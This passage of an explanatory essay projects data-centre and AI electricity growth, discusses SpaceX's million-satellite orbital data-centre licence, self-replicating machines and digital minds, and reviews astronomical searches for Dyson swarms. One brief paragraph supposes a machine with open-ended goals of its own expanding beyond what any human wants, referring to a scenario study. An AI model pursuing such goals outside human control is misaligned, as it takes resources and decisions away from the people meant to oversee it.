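All other uses took 98.5% of electricity in 2024, about 66 times the remaining 1.5%, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.18. The table gives the resulting dates. The 12.7% column uses the average growth rate since 2015, and 2.89% is Nachtrieb and Smith's figure for recent growth in total electricity use.

| Growth of all other use | Data centres grow 12.7% a year | Data centres grow 15% a year |
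|---|---|---|
| None | 2057 | 2052 |
| 2% | 2063 | 2056 |
| 2.89% | 2067 | 2059 |

So 2050 is slightly too early even if no other use of electricity grows, and the later 2050s fit their own figures better.

The 1.5% also covers all data centres, although Nachtrieb and Smith attribute it to AI. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data-centre demand rose by 17% in 2025, which implies about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's electricity. AI's share was much smaller. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If use in other data centres did not fall, the AI-focused ones used at most about a third of the 2024 total, or 0.5% of the world's electricity.

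AI starts from a lower base but is growing faster. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use by 2030. If they kept tripling it every five years and other use grew by 2% a year, they would match that other use around 2050 at the earliest. Nachtrieb and Smith's date could be right, but only if the AI boom, now a few years old, continues for another 25 years.

The IEA projects that all data centres together will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world demand. That is growth of 14% a year, close to Nachtrieb and Smith's rate, but the two forecasts diverge later. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the agency expects the world's electricity use to nearly double by 2050. If data centres' use grew by 15% a year, they would by then use about three quarters as much electricity as the whole world did in 2024. Within the IEA's total, all other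 use could then grow by only about a quarter in 26 years, which seems unlikely because electric cars and air conditioning are spreading.

Electricity is also only about a fifth of the energy that users receive. If data centres matched all other electricity use in 2056, they would draw 5.9 terawatts, or 590 watts for each of ten billion people. That is a quarter of the average person's total energy use today. Data centres would not match all other energy use until about 2071.

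Nachtrieb and Smith's figure of 67 years until the oceans boil is based on all of humanity's energy use growing at 15% a year. Data centres used only 0.23% of the total in 2024, and at that growth rate they would take 40 years to reach today's total. The oceans would boil 67 years after that, or in about 107 years.

### What could slow it down

Nachtrieb and Smith list four things that could slow AI's growth. Electricity could become too expensive for AI services to make a profit. Computers and programs could become more efficient. Companies could shift from training new models, which takes huge bursts of computing, to running existing ones, which takes far less per task. Developers could also run out of good human-written text for training, perhaps by 2032.

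The first is the most convincing, because it gets stronger as demand grows. Efficiency gains have not been enough to stop electricity use from growing so far. The IEA reports that the energy needed for each AI task is falling faster than efficiency has ever improved in the history of energy, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. The number of tasks must therefore have grown by much more than 50%. A shortage of text might slow the training of new models, but it would not stop people from running the models they have.

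Part of the growth in AI computing comes from new users, and that has to end when everyone who wants AI has it. Another part comes from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A person can read only so many answers in a day, but agents can do work that nobody will ever check in detail. This makes computing less dependent on the number of people, though someone still has to pay for the agents' electricity.

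### A million data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, for permission to put up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing the network as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX also cited "the explosive growth of data demands driven by AI" (Fortune, 2026).

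SpaceX's reply to objectors, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (March 2026), says the network would serve "billions of users worldwide". It includes a sample layout of 998,240 satellites between about 690 and 1,000 kilometres up. Half would orbit in almost constant sunlight.

Computing suits space better than most industries because sending results down to the planet takes very little energy and so adds hardly any heat there. Getting rid of 100 gigawatts of heat in space takes about 110 square kilometres of two-sided radiator at 300 kelvin.

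SpaceX hopes to launch satellites that add 100 gigawatts of computing power each year, nearly twice the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, quotes the company's estimate that this would take a million tonnes of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne. But launching a fixed tonnage every year, however large, does not produce exponential growth. If each satellite lasted five years, the network would level off at 500 gigawatts, or 50 watts for each of ten billion people. It would still need almost 50 doublings to reach the Sun's output.

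The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026. Its rules normally require a company to launch half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine. SpaceX had asked for an exemption in its *Waiver Requests*, arguing that its limited use of radio would not keep competitors out. The FCC set looser deadlines instead. SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the network by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040, according to Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", while the FCC said that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes that it is still unclear whether the project is technically feasible.

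A licence is weak evidence that anyone will build the network, let alone a Dyson swarm. The application is more useful as evidence about motives. Demand from billions of users would level off once they had all the computing they wanted, but a company that wanted to reach Type II for its own sake would keep expanding past that point if it could find the money.

### Machines that build machines

In Jones's model, the obstacle to growth is a shrinking number of people to make discoveries. Machines that could do research would remove that obstacle, and if they could do every other job as well, they would also remove the shortage of workers.

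Economists usually assume that extra machines become less and less useful if the number of workers stays the same. A tenth digger adds nothing to a building site with nine drivers. But if machines can drive the diggers, repair them and build more, doubling the machines doubles the output. The stock of machines then grows at

**growth rate = share reinvested × output per machine − share that wears out**

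Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to pay for half of another one, owners reinvest 30% of this output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines then grows by 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10% a year, regardless of the number of people.

In this argument, growth no longer depends on the number of people, but energy can still limit it. If each machine needs the same power, energy use grows as fast as the number of machines, at 10% a year. If efficiency improves by 3% a year, energy use grows by about 7%, which would take humanity from 20 terawatts to the 804 terawatts that solar panels on all land could supply in about 53 years. The machines must also build their own power supply, which becomes harder as the easy sites run out. If scarce energy cut each machine's output by two thirds, reinvesting 30% of it would only just replace the machines that wore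 out, and growth would stop.

Nachtrieb and Smith simulate something similar, without including population in their model. Energy demand grows by 15% a year for AI and 2% a year for everything else, and companies order new power plants to meet it. Solar panels cover the land by about 2100, and fusion reactors use up the deuterium in the oceans by about 2200. By the corrected calculation above, the oceans would have boiled about 70 years before the deuterium ran out, but heat has no effect on demand in the simulation.

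The simulation also does not explain the growth, because the 15% is a fixed input. For the causes, they cite a manuscript by Turliuk and Sterman, who identify several loops that reinforce one another. In one, using AI raises the world's income per person, so people demand more AI. In another, AI becomes cheaper as its use spreads, which also raises demand. The first loop still depends on people wanting more as they grow richer.

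### Who would want the output?

The main objection to growth without births is that people invest in machines so that they, or their heirs, can have more later. A factory that makes only factories is useless unless it eventually leads to something else people want. If ten billion owners had all they wanted, they would have no reason to reinvest 30% of output. In the example above, they could replace worn-out machines by reinvesting 10%, and at that level growth stops.

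The objection is stronger for goods that people consume than for projects. A few very rich owners could not eat or travel enough to use a star's output, but one of them might want to build the largest possible telescope or send probes to every star in the Galaxy. Rivalry could have the same effect. If two governments each wanted more computing than the other, neither would ever have enough, even if both would otherwise have been happy with a tenth as much. They could agree on a limit, as countries have for some weapons, but each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to it.

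Selection could also work faster on machines than on families. Suppose one owner in a thousand keeps reinvesting, and their machines grow in number at 10% a year while everyone else's stay constant. That owner would have half of all the machines after ln(999) ÷ 0.1, or 69 years. The high-fertility group in the earlier example needed 276 years, assuming none of its children left. Children often reject their parents' way of life, whereas a machine can copy its instructions almost perfectly. But the owner would need land, metal and sunlight that belong to other people, and a government could tax or forbid the expansion long before the owner had half of the machines.

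A machine with an open-ended goal of its own could keep expanding even if no human wanted the results. The AI in the Deus Ex Machina scenario from *Projections of Earth's technosphere* does roughly this, but the researchers chose its goals when they wrote the scenario. Whether a real system would have such goals depends on what people build and whether they keep control of it.

### Digital minds

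Some machines might be people. A human brain uses about 20 watts, a fifth of the body's power. If a computer could run a mind on as little, the Sun's output would support

3.83 × 10²⁶ ÷ 20 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵

of them, about twice as many as in Bostrom's argument from the value of unused starlight. Compared with today, total energy use would have grown 19 trillion times and the number of minds 2.3 quadrillion times. Energy use per mind would have fallen from 2,460 watts to 20, a factor of 123.

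A figure of 20 watts per person is plausible, but it implies a strangely large population, and a forecaster has to explain why anyone would create so many minds. One possible answer is Malthusian. Richer parents have not chosen to have more children, but an employer might copy a good digital worker whenever the copy earned more than it cost to run. As copies multiplied, their wages would fall towards the price of electricity and hardware, and the population would grow until energy ran short. Copies would need no childhood, so their number could rise as fast as factories made computers. At 15% growth a year, the population would reach the limit set by the Sun's energy output in about 236 years, compared with about 3,500 years at 1%.

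The copies would still need customers. If they received wages and had wants of their own, they could buy from one another and would take part in the economy much as people do now. If they only worked for humans, demand would again depend on ten billion humans.

Digital minds might also have uses for energy that humans lack, such as thinking faster. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human's would need about 20 kilowatts, if power rose in proportion to speed, and it might well want to experience a thousand years in each calendar year. If ten billion digital minds shared the Sun's output, each would have enough power for 60 million years of thought every second, but signals inside the computer could not travel fast enough to make that possible.

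The 20 watts figure is only a benchmark, because nobody has run a human mind on a computer and nobody knows how much power that would take, or whether it is possible. If it took a hundred times as much, 15% annual growth would end about 31 years sooner. It matters much more whether the computer would have experiences. Some philosophers think that a computer running the right program would have them as we do, and others think that experience depends on living tissue.

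If the second group is right, the population is still ten billion, and the same swarm gives each person 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, enough to run almost two quadrillion simulated brains. If the first group is right, it gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ people 20 watts each. Even those who accept that digital minds are people might disagree about how to count them. A million identical copies thinking the same thought at the same moment could count as a million people or as one, and energy use per person would differ by a factor of a million.

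## What searches for energy-hungry civilisations have found

Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as waste heat. Astronomers can therefore look for civilisations that use a great deal of energy without knowing who lives in them or what they want. Several groups have searched, partly because a single expanding civilisation might eventually fill its galaxy.

### Telling waste heat from dust

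Because collectors turn starlight into infrared, a star or galaxy with many of them would look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared. In a companion to their 2014 paper, Wright and colleagues describe this with an energy balance:

**starlight absorbed + energy from other sources = waste heat + energy sent away in other forms**

In most searches, astronomers assume that the second and fourth terms are zero. The waste heat then equals the starlight absorbed, so measuring it gives the capture fraction. The conversion efficiency makes no difference, because light that a collector fails to convert also turns into heat.

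Hotter objects radiate most strongly at shorter wavelengths. The peak wavelength, in micrometres, is about 2,900 divided by the temperature in kelvin, which gives 0.5 for the Sun's surface and 10 for collectors at 300 kelvin. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths, and the two longest, 12 and 22 micrometres, are suited to detecting collectors at a few hundred kelvin.

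The main difficulty is dust, which absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, as a swarm of energy collectors around a star would. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) notes that dust absorbs about half of a galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light. Most dust is around 20 kelvin, far colder than a typical swarm would be, but dust heated by newborn stars or by a galaxy's central black hole can look much like a swarm.

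### From 163 galaxies to 100,000

In 1999 James Annis checked 163 galaxies for any that were too faint for their type and found none with more than 75% of its light missing. In 2015 a team led by Roger Griffith, which included Wright, published the first large search for waste heat, covering about 100,000 galaxies in the WISE data. None was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared. Fifty could have been turning more than half of it, including Arp 220, a well-known galaxy full of newborn stars. The team presumed that all fifty were natural but had not checked each one, so the survey provided little evidence about civilisations that capture less than half their galaxy's light.

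A survey that finds nothing still limits how common its targets can be. If a share *f* of galaxies have detectable swarms, the chance that *N* galaxies include none is

(1 − *f*)^*N*.

Astronomers usually rule out any *f* that would make this chance less than 5%. For large *N*, the upper limit on *f* is about 3 ÷ *N*. By this rule, at most about one galaxy in 33,000 captures more than 85% of its starlight.

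Lacki searched data from the Planck satellite for a colder kind of galaxy. Much of a galaxy's light comes from red giants hundreds of times as bright as the Sun, and surrounding one with habitable structures could take as much material as the star contains. Lacki suggested that a civilisation might instead fill its galaxy with dust-sized antennas until the galaxy was opaque. From outside, it would be barely warmer than the universe's 2.7-kelvin background radiation, and bright at microwave wavelengths. The search would have revealed any such galaxy among some three million, but none of the sources Lacki examined fits that description.

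Lacki combined this with the earlier searches and concluded that Type III societies are "so rare that they basically do not exist". That conclusion was stronger than the evidence supported in 2016, because the Planck search applies only to galaxies that are completely enclosed and extremely cold, and a civilisation with warm collectors around a third of its stars could have escaped every search up to then.

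### A flawed limit and a better one

*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) sets an upper limit on the waste heat from each of 19,617 galaxies by treating all of the galaxy's infrared at 12 or 22 micrometres as waste heat. The typical limit was 1.7% to 2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours, depending on the temperature assumed. Galaxies also emit infrared naturally, so the true figures should be lower.

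Huang and colleagues also conclude that at most one galaxy in 6,200 gives off more than 21% of a Milky Way's starlight as waste heat at 300 kelvin. This doesn't follow, because they got the figure by dividing three by the number of galaxies whose upper limits on waste heat are below 21%. A galaxy that really gave off that much heat would have a higher limit, so they would have left it out of the count. About 5% of their galaxies, nearly a thousand, have limits above 21%. Most are probably just dusty, but the infrared measurements alone can't rule out waste heat in any of them. They also removed galaxies with the colours of starbursts or active black holes, and they acknowledge that this could remove a real Type III civilisation.

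*The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) studied only 129 galaxies but modelled each one in detail. It fitted two models to each galaxy's brightness at up to 24 wavelengths, from ultraviolet to mid-infrared. Both models included stars, dust and a central black hole, and one also included a swarm. A galaxy's visible and ultraviolet light shows roughly how many young stars it has and how much dust surrounds them, and so how much infrared the dust should emit. A swarm would add to that infrared.

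Adding a swarm to the model did not improve the fit to any of the 129 galaxies enough to justify including it. The tightest limits came from 29 galaxies that form few new stars and have no dominant black hole. For these, the median upper limit on the capture fraction was 0.3%.

To find out what they might have missed, the group added artificial swarms at 300 kelvin to the real measurements and repeated the fits.

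| Starlight captured | Artificial swarms detected, out of 129 | Upper limit on the share of galaxies with such swarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 14.6% |
| 10% | 28 | 10.1% |
| 25% | 112 | 2.6% |

The last column comes from the formula above, with *N* equal to the number of swarms the group detected. For swarms that capture 25% of the starlight,

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/112) ≈ 2.6%.

If they had detected all 129 artificial swarms, the limit would have been 2.3%.

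The limit is sound for swarms of this kind, but the galaxies came from an atlas of nearby examples of many types, not a random sample. The limit also does not apply to swarms colder than about 100 kelvin, which radiate mostly at wavelengths the group did not use. Black holes surrounded by hot dust are also hard to tell apart from swarms. In the galaxy M77, the fit attributed 18% of the starlight to a swarm, but a model with only a dusty black hole worked about as well. When the group left out the centre of the galaxy, the figure fell to 10%, with a wide margin of error.

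### Seven suspicious stars

Searches of single stars can detect much smaller civilisations. Jugaku and Nishimura found no nearly complete Dyson swarm around 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light years. In 2024, Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven, all red dwarfs, with unexplained infrared emission.

Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for a natural cause. Young stars often have discs of warm dust, but these seven looked like ordinary mature red dwarfs, and they found no clear explanation. A better explanation is a distant dusty galaxy almost directly behind each star, because WISE's images at 12 and 22 micrometres are so blurred that the two merge into one source.

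In 2025, radio astronomers showed that the infrared light attributed to candidate G came from a galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then compared the exact positions of the other stars with those of the infrared sources and searched older images for faint neighbours. In another *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine candidates D and E, and found a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from each star. The table gives the swarm that best fitted each star's original data and what astronomers now think.

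| Candidate | Starlight captured | Temperature | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 138 K | Probably a background galaxy |
| B | 7% | 275 K | Background source |
| C | 14% | 187 K | Background source |
| D | 16% | 178 K | Background galaxy, seen with Webb |
| E | 8% | 180 K | Background galaxy, seen with Webb |
| F | 17% | 176 K | None yet |
| G | 13% | 100 K | Background galaxy with an active black hole |

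Candidate F is weaker than the last column suggests, because Ren and colleagues had found no obvious sign of contamination in D or E either, and Webb then showed a galaxy behind each. Korn and colleagues also studied three similar stars, H, I and J, which had failed one of the original quality tests. Ren and colleagues found marginal signs of contamination in H and J but none in I.

Suazo's group had thought that background galaxies could explain only a few of the candidates. They estimated that a suitable galaxy would lie close behind about one star in 83,000. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both long wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. As Zackrisson and colleagues point out, some of those stars may have been detectable at these wavelengths only because of a galaxy behind them. Applied instead to all five million stars, the same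 rate gives about 60 alignments. That is probably an overestimate, because other tests would have removed some, but it is easily enough to explain seven candidates.

### What follows from finding nothing

The absence of swarms limits the product of two shares:

**share of galaxies with civilisations × share of those in which one expands to galaxy scale**

The limit from Curtis and colleagues implies that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain a civilisation that captures at least 25% of the galaxy's starlight. If every galaxy has civilisations, then one has expanded this far in fewer than 2.6% of them. But if only one galaxy in fifty has any, one could have expanded this far in every galaxy that has them.

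The limit becomes much stricter if civilisations are common within each galaxy, since only one has to expand. If every galaxy has had 1,000 civilisations, each with the same independent chance of expanding, that chance would have to be below about 1 in 37,000. It is therefore hard to believe that civilisations are both common and likely to expand to galaxy scale.

A short calculation shows how far the evidence should change someone's mind. Suppose that one of three hypotheses is true and that each starts with a probability of one third:

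- Civilisations exist elsewhere and some expand, so that a share *s* of galaxies have warm swarms that capture 25% of the starlight.
- Civilisations exist elsewhere but none expands that far.
- No civilisations exist elsewhere.

Curtis and colleagues would have detected such swarms in 112 galaxies, so on the first hypothesis the chance of finding none is (1 − *s*)¹¹². On the other two it is 1, ignoring false alarms. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first hypothesis after the search is

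(1 − *s*)¹¹² ÷ [(1 − *s*)¹¹² + 1 + 1].

| *s* | Chance of finding no swarms | Probability that some expand, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 3% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 31% |

The result depends heavily on *s*. The search almost rules out the possibility that a tenth of galaxies have such swarms, but it barely changes the probability that one in a thousand does. The survey of 100,000 galaxies rules out even one galaxy in a thousand having a civilisation that captures more than 85% of the starlight.

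The searches can't show whether other civilisations exist but don't expand, or don't exist at all, because both explanations predict exactly what astronomers have found. Someone who thought one twice as likely as the other before the searches should still think so afterwards. Haqq-Misra and Baum's sustainability solution, in which fast growth cannot last, fits the evidence just as well as an empty universe does.

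Lacki further concludes that we are alone in the observable universe, doomed, or both. This follows only if civilisations able to travel between stars would build Type III societies, which is the point in dispute. Vidal and colleagues object to arguments of this kind because people have barely begun to search systematically, even for old probes in our own solar system. That is a good reply to Hart, who argued from the absence of visitors to Earth, but it is less effective against the galaxy surveys, because a galaxy that had lost most of its visible light would be hard to miss.

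Other galaxies also provide better evidence than our own of how often civilisations fill their galaxies. Wright and colleagues note that we might only have been able to evolve in a galaxy that no civilisation had filled, in which case ours would be empty even if most others were full. That doesn't explain why other galaxies look empty too.

A civilisation could occupy most of a galaxy's stars and escape nearly every search so far. If ten billion people lived at each star and used as much energy each as we do, they would use less than a trillionth of the galaxy's light. Civilisations might also prefer small stars, which last far longer than bright ones. By Lacki's figures for the stars around us, about 97% of starlight comes from stars brighter than the Sun, so enclosing every fainter star would capture only about 3%.

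### How much energy a detectable civilisation uses

Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, who uses their method to look for us. The smallest patch of sky the astronomer could examine would contain about a thousand stars, which together emit as much light as some 500 Suns. Swarms in that patch would have to capture the output of roughly 15 to 100 Suns for the astronomer to notice them. Humanity's solar panels in space cover about 0.1 square kilometres and produce about 40 megawatts of heat. Curtis and colleagues say we would have to capture around 10²⁰ times as much energy as these panels do for such a search to detect us.

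That comparison leaves out energy used on the ground, which is nearly all of humanity's energy use. If we count all 20 terawatts, the gap is a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁴, which would take nearly 1,700 years to close at 2% growth a year.

The search of single stars can detect much lower energy use. Candidates D and E each give off at most 3% as much light as the Sun, so a swarm that captured a tenth of either star's light would collect about 10²⁴ watts. That is still more than 50 billion times what humanity uses. Shared among ten billion people, it would give each person about 10¹⁴ watts, five times humanity's present total. At today's energy use per person, it would support more than 4 × 10²⁰ people.

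These searches could therefore detect only civilisations with a vast population or enormous energy use per person. Kopparapu and colleagues propose that ten billion people could live well on 24 terawatts, but a civilisation using that little would be far too faint to detect. Even a Type I civilisation would use only a hundred-millionth of the energy that those suspected swarms would collect. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of detections about how many civilisations stop growing at or below Type I.

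### Observations that would tell more

Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their search to about ten million already measured galaxies. Each fit now takes days of computing, but a trained neural network could do one in about 0.02 seconds, or the whole set in just over two days. Using only the wavelengths available for such a large sample, the group detected about 90% of the artificial 25% swarms in elliptical galaxies and 44% of those in spirals. If the larger search could detect half of such swarms overall and found none, the limit would fall from 2.6% of galaxies to about one in 1.7 million. In the example above, the probability of even the hypothesis that one galaxy in a million has such swarms would drop from 33% to about 0.3%.

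False alarms will be the harder problem. If one galaxy in 100,000 naturally resembled a swarm, the search would produce a hundred false candidates. Light from hot hydrogen can help distinguish dust from a swarm, because dust makes the light redder and a swarm does not. The best places to look are the outskirts of galaxies that form few stars, since they contain little dust and lie far from the central black hole. NASA's SPHEREx telescope is already mapping the sky at 102 wavelengths from 0.75 to 5 micrometres, which will help separate starlight from hot dust. PRIMA, a proposed space telescope, would measure cooler dust and swarms at 24 to 261 micrometres.

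For single stars, the obvious next step is to examine candidates F and I with Webb. New searches should also check early whether the infrared comes from the star's exact position. This check won't catch every background galaxy, so astronomers ultimately need a sky survey with sharper mid-infrared images.

None of these improvements would reveal civilisations like ours, which would have to be found by other methods. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away instruments like ours could detect Earth's technology. The large radio telescope array now under construction could pick up the beams of our most powerful planetary radar from 12,000 light years away, if they happened to point at it. Mobile phone networks would be detectable from only four light years away. A future space telescope could also search the air of nearby planets for industrial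 gases such as nitrogen dioxide, though over much shorter distances than for radar.

Finding even one nearby civilisation that had not expanded would do more to explain why other galaxies look empty than finding no waste heat in millions more of them. Civilisations would then probably be common, so the absence of detected Dyson swarms would more likely be due to civilisations not expanding than to their being rare.
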